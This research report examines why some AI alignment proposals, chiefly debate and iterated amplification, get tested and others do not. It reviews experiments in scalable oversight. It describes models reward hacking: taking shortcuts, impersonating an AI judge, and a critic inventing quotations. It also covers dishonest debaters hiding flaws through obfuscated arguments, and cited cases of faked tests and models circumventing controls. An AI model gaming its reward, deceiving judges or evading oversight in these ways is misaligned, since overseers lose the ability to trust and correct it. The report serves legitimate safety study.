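# Why some alignment proposals get tested empirically and others never do

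## What counts as an alignment proposal and what counts as a test

AI alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some of it developed within machine learning, where researchers routinely run experiments. The rest developed in essays, forum posts and theory papers, which usually described a way to train or supervise a very capable system and argued that the result should be trustworthy, but reported no experiment. Some of these ideas are now standard practice. Others went untested for years, and a few have barely been tested as of late 2026.

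Bowman, Hyun and colleagues wrote in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that there were many promising proposals for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, but relatively little empirical work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the evidence for one of the best-known proposals, debate between AI systems before a human judge, as mainly theoretical. It is not obvious why researchers took up some proposals and not others, and the answer matters to anyone deciding what to work on or fund.

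### Training by reward, and work that nobody can check

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides that training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model for use. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones, making outputs like the good ones more likely.

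In mathematics and programming, the reward can often come from a computer checking the answer. For most other work, people have to say which output they prefer. Since nobody can pay people to read millions of outputs, developers usually train a reward model, a second model that learns from a limited set of human judgements to predict the score a person would give.

All of this depends on how well the reward tracks what people wanted. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what its designers meant it to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which can disable its vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans up.

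In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts. The models exploited the shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs. Two of the models, both from DeepSeek, shared the same pre-training. The one that then learned mainly from worked examples cheated in 0.6% of runs, while the one that went straight into reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9%. Their post-training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

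Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge unaided, though the emphasis has shifted since 2016. Amodei and colleagues were concerned that careful supervision takes too long. In their example of a cleaning robot, a user could judge the robot's work by inspecting the office for a few hours, but training doesn't allow time for that and relies on quicker signals, such as visible dirt on the floor. Bowman and colleagues were concerned that the system may outperform its supervisors on most of the skills the task requires, in which case more time may not help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) warns that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers well before any of it is too hard for an expert to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least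 75% of their new code, and reviewers are falling behind even on code that an expert could understand.

Experimenters can easily simulate a shortage of time, but simulating a shortage of skill takes more ingenuity because someone still has to know the right answer.

### What a proposal has to contain

An alignment proposal, in the sense used here, is a method described in enough detail to say what a developer would build or train and why the result should behave as intended. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asked for more than that. He put four questions to every proposal:

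- Would people like the result if the model really did pursue the objective it was trained on? (outer alignment)
- Would training in fact produce a model that pursues that objective, and not some other one that happens to earn the same reward? (inner alignment)
- Could a leading team afford the procedure without losing its lead? (training competitiveness)
- Would the finished system be capable enough for the jobs people want done? (performance competitiveness)

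The last two are good questions for a developer to ask, but they are too strict as entry requirements because researchers can learn from testing a method that nobody could afford to use.

Three kinds of work are easy to confuse with proposals. The first is a problem statement, which describes what goes wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is mostly a problem statement, although it suggests possible remedies. It identifies five problems as "ready for experimentation today" and sketches starter experiments, such as one where an agent has to move a block through a room full of vases without being told not to break them. A problem statement can therefore include experiments without committing anyone to a method.

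An evaluation, such as Thaman's benchmark, measures how an existing system behaves. The benchmark may provide the measure that a proposal needs, but it includes no method for building a better-behaved system, though Thaman also tests some fixes to the task environment.

A research area is an even looser category, a family of questions and techniques such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Counting the papers in an area reveals little about whether any one proposal in it has been tested. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by area. The largest area, with 39% of the papers, was "enhancing human feedback". It covers both ordinary training on human ratings, which every large developer uses, and debate, which Delaney and colleagues considered too undeveloped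 to help with deployed systems. A funder who saw only the 39% figure might overestimate how much work debate receives.

One borderline case is eliciting latent knowledge, the attempt to get a model to report information it holds but might not otherwise output, because it is a problem with several candidate methods.

### Six levels of testing

"Tested" can mean anything from a classroom exercise to worldwide use. The field has no agreed scale, so this report uses its own, set out below.

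1. **Stated only.** There is a description and an argument, possibly a proof, and no experiment.
2. **Premise tested.** Someone has run an experiment on an assumption that the proposal relies on, without running the proposal itself.
3. **Procedure run in a toy setting.** The method has run on a small artificial task, such as a grid world, in which the experimenter knows the whole environment.
4. **Procedure run on language models.** Existing models play the parts that the proposal describes, usually because someone has prompted them to, but nobody trains a model with the method.
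5. **Procedure used to train language models.** The method supplies the training signal and changes the model.
6. **Procedure used in deployed systems.** Developers rely on the method in systems that people actually use.

The step from level 4 to level 5 matters, at least for debate. Bowman and colleagues explain that prompting two copies of a model to argue only approximates the proposal, because the full version needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other. Level 6 is rarer still. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading company uses a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production, though companies do not publish everything they do.

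Ideas can skip levels or move up late. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts methods for cautious agents from tabular reinforcement learning, where the problem is small enough to list every situation in a table, into a protocol for overseeing deployed agents. The scale also records how far a procedure has got regardless of how well it worked, so a method that failed badly in training still sits at level 5.

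### Premise, procedure and safety claim

A good result can conceal a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone proposes "flagging", in which an AI system writes a forty-sentence technical report and must mark the sentence most likely to be wrong. A human judge checks only that sentence, and the system gains reward if it passes and loses reward if it fails. The hope is that one careful check will keep the system honest throughout the report.

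A premise test could be run without AI. The proposal assumes that people judge a single marked sentence better than they judge forty, so an experimenter could plant errors in some reports, mark them by hand, and compare readers who see the marks with readers who don't. If the marks make no difference, the proposal probably won't work. Even if they help a lot, the test doesn't show whether a model would mark the right sentence.

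To test the procedure, the experimenter has to train one model by flagging and another by ordinary ratings, then compare both sets of reports with the ground truth (the correct answers, which the experimenter has but the judge never sees). If the model trained by flagging makes fewer errors, that is a real result, and a company might adopt the method because of it.

The safety claim, by contrast, is that flagging keeps a system trustworthy when its overseers can no longer check its work. An obvious way for a model to cheat is to flag a harmless sentence and leave the bad one unflagged. Fewer errors on average would not rule this out. A more relevant experiment would train the model to cheat this way and test whether judges with no knowledge of the subject ever notice.

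Real experiments on oversight also need a judge who knows less than the experimenter. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021 but no one had yet tested. The model is more capable than the ordinary participants but less capable than experts. Participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result only at the end. In the trial, an existing answer key replaced the experts, and participants oversaw the model by chatting with it, knowing it was unreliable. They answered specialised exam questions and questions about a long story they had five minutes to read. People using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results come from 100 questions and four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded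 a fifth person from each group who scored too well unaided to count as a non-expert.

This is evidence that researchers can study oversight with present models, which was the purpose of the trial. It is weak evidence for a safety claim, since developers had trained the assistant to be helpful and it had no incentive to mislead anyone. The essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives more general reasons for caution. A system that behaves well in tests may only be good at hiding what it does, or may behave differently once people can no longer correct it. The systems available for study may be too weak to show the behaviour that matters, and later ones may be so far beyond human ability that today's results no longer apply.

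The worry about weak systems is now somewhat less serious. Bodkin and colleagues cite recorded cases of faked tests, destructive actions and models circumventing system controls, so researchers now have examples of the behaviour to study. The other three worries remain, and the worry about concealment probably becomes more serious as models improve.

### Four explanations and what they predict

**Testability** is the most charitable explanation. A test needs a model that can do what the proposal requires and a way to measure success, and researchers start when they have both. If this is right, tests should begin soon after suitable models and measures appear, regardless of who wrote the proposal, and an idea whose central terms nobody can measure should remain untested however much people admire it. Bowman and colleagues lean toward this explanation when they attribute the difficulty of empirical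 work to the lack of systems that broadly exceed human abilities. An idea that went untested for years when anyone could easily have tried it would count against this explanation.

If **fashion** explains which proposals get tested, work on a proposal should pick up when a well-known researcher adopts it or a grant programme opens, and drop off when the researcher or funder moves on, even if nothing technical has changed. In an earlier case from cancer research, Fujimura (1988) found that proponents of oncogene theory, which holds that normal genes can turn into cancer genes, successfully marketed it to colleagues, funding agencies and suppliers as a package with the DNA techniques for testing it. The case shows why fashion and testability are hard to separate, because a theory that comes with experiments ready to run has a good chance of becoming fashionable.

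If **compute access**, meaning access to enough computing power and to the most capable models, determines what gets tested, costly tests should happen only inside companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the current cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Delaney and colleagues note that the largest models are sometimes out of academics' reach. The effect should appear mainly between levels 4 and 5, since an outsider can pay to prompt a commercial model far more easily than retrain one. Limited compute access cannot explain why nobody has run a grid-world experiment on a proposal, because such experiments run on a laptop.

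If company incentives shape which proposals get tested, those that also improve products should be tested first. Delaney and colleagues list usefulness, reputation and regulation as three commercial motives for safety research. Their example of usefulness is training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique and turned out to make models more helpful. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that economic incentives may also keep companies from thoroughly studying, or publicising, findings that could hurt their products. When a result is missing, then, it may be because nobody ran the test or because a company ran it and didn't publish an unfavourable result.

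Human feedback fits all four explanations, so it is a poor case for choosing between them. More useful cases are proposals for which the explanations give different predictions, such as one that is inexpensive to test but has no use in a product, or one that has famous backers but nothing to measure.

### The cases, and what they cannot show

Four of the cases are well-known proposals that began largely as arguments: debate, iterated amplification (which answers hard questions by combining answers to easier ones), eliciting latent knowledge, and impact measures (which penalise an AI for disturbing its surroundings). The rest are for contrast. Researchers tested human feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, almost as soon as they were proposed. Quantilizers, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda are more mathematical,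 and researchers have run far fewer experiments on them.

A handful of famous proposals is not a random sample, so it does not show what share of alignment ideas ever get tested. The selection also makes it harder to explain why some proposals get tested and others don't. Most of these proposals are famous partly because prominent people wrote or promoted them, which leaves few proposals by obscure authors for comparison and makes it hard to judge whether fashion explains which ones get tested. Some proposals may also be famous because they were tested.

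Larger surveys don't remove the problem. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organises some 800 links, but it uses only public information and by its own description covers mostly "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems one can already write a paper about. The essay *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* argues that the problems company leaders and policymakers find hard to see are more dangerous, because leaders may deploy a system without solving them. Proposals for such problems may well exist in private notes or conversations. These records also omit companies' unpublished experiments and ideas that people dropped before writing them up, perhaps because there was no way to test them.

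## Debate between AI systems

Ordinary human feedback works only as long as people can recognise good behaviour. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems when people can no longer do this. One system gives an answer, a second argues against it, and the first defends it. They continue until their disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

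### How the game works

In the simplest version, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Reinforcement learning trains the debaters, which can be copies of one model, to win by using the judge's verdicts as reward. A reward model can replace the human judge in most debates. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, and if training worked, it could have defended that answer.

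Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, in which each side has made its strongest move, rather than a full comparison of the two places. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has in effect conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

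The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and training should produce honest debaters. Irving and colleagues thought only experiments could establish whether the claim holds in a given setting, and they listed reasons for doubt. One is belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion.

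### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theoretical case for debate uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. It models the human judge as a fast algorithm. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P, where the number of steps needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem. If one AI system supplies a solution for the judge to check, the judge can handle the class NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, as with a completed sudoku. Each further round of rebuttal extends the range. When the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, debate covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

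Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate how many primes there are below a billion. Alice gives a total, and the judge asks her for the count in each half of the range and checks that the two add up. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, so Bob names the half he disputes and Alice has to split that one. After about thirty halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and one small check, and Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start.

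Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. The proof relies on two assumptions that later caused problems: that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to identify a digit from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and committed to different labels, one true and one false. They took turns revealing a pixel, and the judge then picked the label that better fitted the revealed pixels. From six random pixels, the judge alone identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images, where an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible false labels won. With four pixels, accuracy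 rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the dishonest debater could change its label partway through, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%.

The debaters in this experiment could not lie about a pixel, however, and they were untrained search programs that tried thousands of continuations against the judge. The experiment therefore tested the debate game but not the training of debaters. Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier the following year, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) reports.

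### People in the debaters' place

Language models in 2018 could not sustain an argument, but the essay *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* pointed out that researchers could test debate without them by having people play both the debaters and the judge. A team at OpenAI did this in the second half of 2019, and Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the experiments in *Writeup*.

The debaters argued over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by any means available. The team first planned to compare judges' accuracy with two baselines, their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation. It replaced that plan with a tougher standard, which required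 judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very capable and motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The team then changed the rules so that each round narrowed the debate to one disputed claim and the judge ruled only on the last one. Dishonest debaters responded by exploiting vague wording, claiming afterwards to have meant whatever suited them. So the team added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent taken at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know where the debate went next, so it can't adjust the meaning to fit. (With human debaters, a teammate who had read only the earlier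 part of the debate could play the copy.)

None of these rules solved a problem that Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* at the end of 2020, which they called **obfuscated arguments**. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of smaller primes that is extremely hard to factor. The honest debater says that the number has smaller factors and cites a standard mathematical test. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks some number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But a debater who could reliably say which one, however often the opponent repeated the trick, could factor the number. The honest debater can only tell the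 judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that the test is not. But the method is more general. A debater defending a false claim can choose a related statement that has about an even chance of being true, then assert both the statement and that it implies the false claim. In formal logic, exactly one of these assertions is false, and it is hard to tell which. Ten rounds of splitting in this way produce 1,024 assertions, only one of them false, so a judge who checks a few will almost certainly find nothing wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

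Debate is less promising in theory when the debaters have limited computing power, because a judge can then trust essentially only the conclusions that the debaters could verify step by step with their own resources. Experts are often right about things that cannot be shown this way in an argument of manageable length, because they rely on experience and on concepts that a layperson lacks.

Barnes and Christiano's work bears directly on the safety claim because it had a knowledgeable debater lie to a judge who knew too little to check, and its results count against debate. It shows that a dishonest debater can hide the flaws in an argument, but not how often this strategy would win. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and people may be better or worse at the strategy than a trained model would be.

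### Reading comprehension, 2022 to 2024

The next group of experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The set already had many questions with agreed answers, and a judge who hasn't read the stories can rarely guess the answers because the stories are fiction.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid freelance writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the answers while able to consult the story. Workers who also saw short quotations picked by the writers did better than those who had only the story, but adding the arguments did not clearly improve their results further. Since debate is supposed to involve an exchange, the group added written rebuttals and allowed five minutes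 per judgement in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they had also read the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance.

These judges had little time but could still look things up, a mild version of the problem debate is meant to solve. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let judges read the story themselves. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could reveal short passages, which the software verified as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop.

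For comparison, Michael and colleagues introduced **consultancy**, which most later experiments have adopted. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer and must argue for whichever answer is assigned. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, the difference disappeared. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing, or at deceiving, for the format to matter. They developed the consultancy condition only partway through collecting data, so the two groups are not perfectly matched.

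Michael and colleagues designed consultancy, the baseline for debate, as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, in which the model actively misleads people half of the time. A real assistant would usually be right more often, so beating consultancy does not show that debate would beat current practice.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got the positive result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They again hid the story from the judge. To make the debaters more persuasive, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. Human judges scored 60% with no help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%.

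The change in judges' accuracy as the experts became more persuasive is more relevant to the safety claim than those averages. Judges became less accurate in consultancies but more accurate in debates, because debaters assigned the right answer gained more from the extra skill than debaters assigned the wrong one. If that pattern held for much stronger systems, debate would work as Irving and colleagues hoped. The obvious objection is that the judges lacked information rather than ability. They could follow any passage from the story once a debater showed it to them, and the certified quotations gave honest debaters a kind of proof that is rarely available in real disputes.

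*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, where a weaker AI judge could see everything the stronger debaters saw. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat the harder baseline of letting the judge answer alone. So at least part of debate's earlier success probably came from debaters finding evidence for a judge who couldn't look for it.

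### A reply from theory, and a safety case

Theorists had meanwhile revisited the assumption of unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation to win, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more.

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed **prover-estimator debate**, which addresses obfuscated arguments by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then pick an estimate, argue that it is too high or too low, and continue the debate on that claim. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give even odds to "no factor below X" and to "no factor above X", which is far too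 little support for the liar's conclusion. To win, the liar would have to show which of the two deserves better odds, which neither side knows.

The proof that honesty wins under these rules requires the honest argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the overall answer. This is a serious restriction because honest arguments in the physics debates often had so many steps that the judge needed to be at least 99% confident in each one. The experiments of 2026 use simpler protocols, so how well models would play this one is still unknown.

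Also in 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The argument has four steps: training has made the agent good at the debate game; an agent good at the game is mostly honest; continued training keeps it honest during use; and the setting can tolerate occasional errors.

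The safety argument for debate is still a sketch because much of its support is missing. Nobody has shown that training settles on the honest strategy that the theory predicts. Nor is there a guarantee that the model will try a wide enough range of behaviour during training, and training can't correct behaviour the model never tries. Obfuscated arguments could also let a dishonest debater win. Even a sound argument of this kind would cover only settings where a few errors do little harm, which excludes any task where one false answer could be a disaster.

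### Debate as a source of reward

The safety case also needs debate to supply a reward that developers can trust. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested that step without training any models. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge labelled the solution right or wrong. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its own solution with no critic. This makes the comparison fairer than one with ordinary consultancy, where a model can be assigned a wrong answer to defend.

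Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one of the pairs where debate made no difference, both models came from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family. Without a critic, 67% to 82% of the judge's correct verdicts showed signs of independent checking, but with one only 16% to 31% did, and the judge had started summarising what the critic wrote.

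Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. Still, the finding gives developers something to measure before they rely on debate. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, so a single critique may work as well as a full debate when the aim is only to label answers.

Training on such labels is a harder test, because training pushes a model to exploit the judge's mistakes. Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters on QuALITY questions, and Arnesen's group found that this made judges more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reported the first large comparison with a standard training method, using a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class trained at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems.

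The baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, in which an AI judge replaces the human rater. The model being trained wrote a solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, who argued against the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times on each problem. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The experimenters knew the correct answers but didn't use them in either kind of training.

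In the baseline, the solver learned to hack the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. For example, by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included commentary that impersonated the judge. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than the baseline's, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. They are probably right, because a developer without the ground truth can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop training.

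The result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to hack the judge unless developers limit what the debaters can do. Even with the word limit, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them because attacking earned reward. Wells and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a smaller model on easier problems, found that accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

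When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. This counts against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. When the solver was allowed to reply, final accuracy rose close to what the normal judge had achieved without a reply. A second round can therefore matter in training, even though Elasky and colleagues found it useless for labelling.

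This training experiment comes closest to testing the safety claim, because the solver became more capable than its judge. But it concerns mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, and the judge and solver are similar models. A system that had learned to deceive would be a harder test than anything in the experiment. Kenton and colleagues did instruct the solver to give wrong answers, which they describe as a relatively mild test, and training soon overrode the instruction, with or without debate.

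### Human judges and weaker AI judges

All of these training runs used AI judges, while the original proposal called for a human judge. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues) compared human and AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text to quote from. The human judges were not experts, and about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic.

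Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, but showed no real change among those who questioned a consultant instead (51.3% to 48.8%). Results for the AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance.

The contrast is less clear than the title suggests. Most of the AI judges started with far more knowledge than the people did, and Sonnet was still more accurate after its decline than people were after their improvement. Carro and colleagues also ran a version in which they prompted AI judges to hold true or false beliefs, which lowered starting accuracy to about 50%. In that version, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about 7 and 10 points.

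The human result matters more for the safety claim, because the debater knew more than the judge and many judges had to be talked out of a mistake. The direction of the result is encouraging and addresses part of the worry about belief bias. But accuracy was only 57.6% on questions with two options, which is little better than chance and far below the 90% standard the OpenAI team had set. Accuracy after debate reached 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave confident judges more weight.

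### Levels and dates

The original proposal for debate included a toy experiment, and tests of its main premise came later, so debate did not move up the six levels of testing in order.

| Level | First reached | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Procedure run in a toy setting | May 2018 | A digit-recognition game simple enough for a search program to play well |
| 2. Premise tested in ordinary language | 2019 | People playing the debaters |
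| 4. Procedure run on language models | 2023 | A version of GPT-4 that could read a whole story, and questions with agreed answers |
| 5. Procedure used to train language models | 2023 on reading questions; August 2026 against a standard baseline | Models able to argue and to judge, problems with checkable answers, and access to a large developer's training systems |
| 6. Procedure used in deployed systems | No documented case | |

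Better models explain when debate reached levels 4 and 5, but not the timing of everything else. The main experiment by Michael and colleagues used human debaters and human judges, so the state of AI in 2018 would not have prevented it.

The difficulty of training with debate may be part of the reason no company is known to have reached level 6. Kenton and colleagues report that debate takes more training steps than the baseline to reach its best accuracy and makes reinforcement learning harder to run. They name tasks without a checkable answer as an important next step, and developers would need debate most for those tasks.

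## Iterated amplification and the experiments on breaking tasks into parts

Iterated amplification gives a person a team of assistants, each a copy of the model in training, whereas debate gives a weak judge two opponents to listen to. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks so large that no one can do them alone or reliably judge the result, such as designing a city's transit system.

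### How the cycle works

A person receives a hard question and breaks it into easier ones. Copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results into an answer to the original question. Developers then train the model to give that answer directly. The cycle repeats with the improved model.

At first the model's answers are useless, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. Later the person mostly splits questions into parts for the model and combines its answers. If all goes well, the final model gives the answers that an enormous team of copies of the person would have reached. To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and this second model produces the training data for the first.

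In a scaled-down version of one of their test tasks, eight people, numbered 1 to 8, pass a parcel around by a fixed rule: 1 always hands it to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, and so on. The person in charge can look up any single handover but can't follow a long chain.

- **Round one.** Who has the parcel two passes after person 1? The person in charge looks up two handovers, from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 2, and answers "2". After many such questions, the model can answer any two-pass question at once.
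- **Round two.** Who has it four passes after person 1? The person in charge asks one copy of the model where the parcel is two passes after person 1 and gets "2". Another copy gives "5" for two passes after person 2. The answer is 5, and the model now learns to answer four-pass questions at once.

Each round doubles the length of the chain. After five rounds the model can handle thirty-two passes, although the person never combined more than two answers at a time.

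DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its program for Go, chess and shogi, in a way similar to iterated amplification. A search through possible moves improves on the program's first guess, and the program learns to imitate the search. But AlphaZero's training also uses the result of each game. Amplification has no outside score, so the only standard for a good answer is the way the person splits questions and combines the results.

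### What has to be true for it to work

The proposal assumes that people can split hard tasks into parts that someone can answer or judge with little context. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is a modest requirement. A team of model copies needn't be efficient, because if ten copies do even 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. They also point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics that copies of a model would not have. The analogy is weaker than it looks, since employees bring years of understanding to each task. A student solving an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook relies on concepts from the earlier chapters, and it is unclear how to convey those to a helper who sees only a fragment of the exercise.

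The proposal also assumes that errors and bad intentions don't build up from round to round. Suppose the model in the parcel game gets 99% of two-pass questions right and later rounds add no new mistakes. It will get about 98% of four-pass questions right, but only about 85% of thirty-two-pass questions.

Bad intentions are harder to measure. The safety argument is that a trustworthy person with trustworthy assistants makes a trustworthy team, and that a model trained to imitate this team will be trustworthy too. The last step is doubtful because, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the model may solve a task in a completely different way from the team. Matching the team's answers in training therefore doesn't show that the model shares the team's aims.

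### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five algorithmic tasks, including the parcel problem with up to 64 positions and finding the distance between two points in a network. They compared amplification with ordinary training on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 consultations with the expert who split up the questions.

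It was not obvious that this would work, because the model learns from a team made up largely of copies of itself. Its training target therefore changes as it improves, and early mistakes could have ruined all the later training, though they did not in these tasks.

The expert, however, was a hand-written program, and the experiments involved no human and no natural language. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks into parts. The researchers also supplied a set of practice questions that covered every subquestion the model would meet. For a realistic task, someone would have to construct that set. A shortest-path problem also gives a model little opportunity to show bad intentions.

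### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a non-profit research lab, studied a question those experiments left out, which was whether people can solve hard problems by working on small pieces when nobody sees the whole. Ought calls this approach **factored cognition**. Language models were still too weak to do the work, so Ought used human participants, as OpenAI did for debate.

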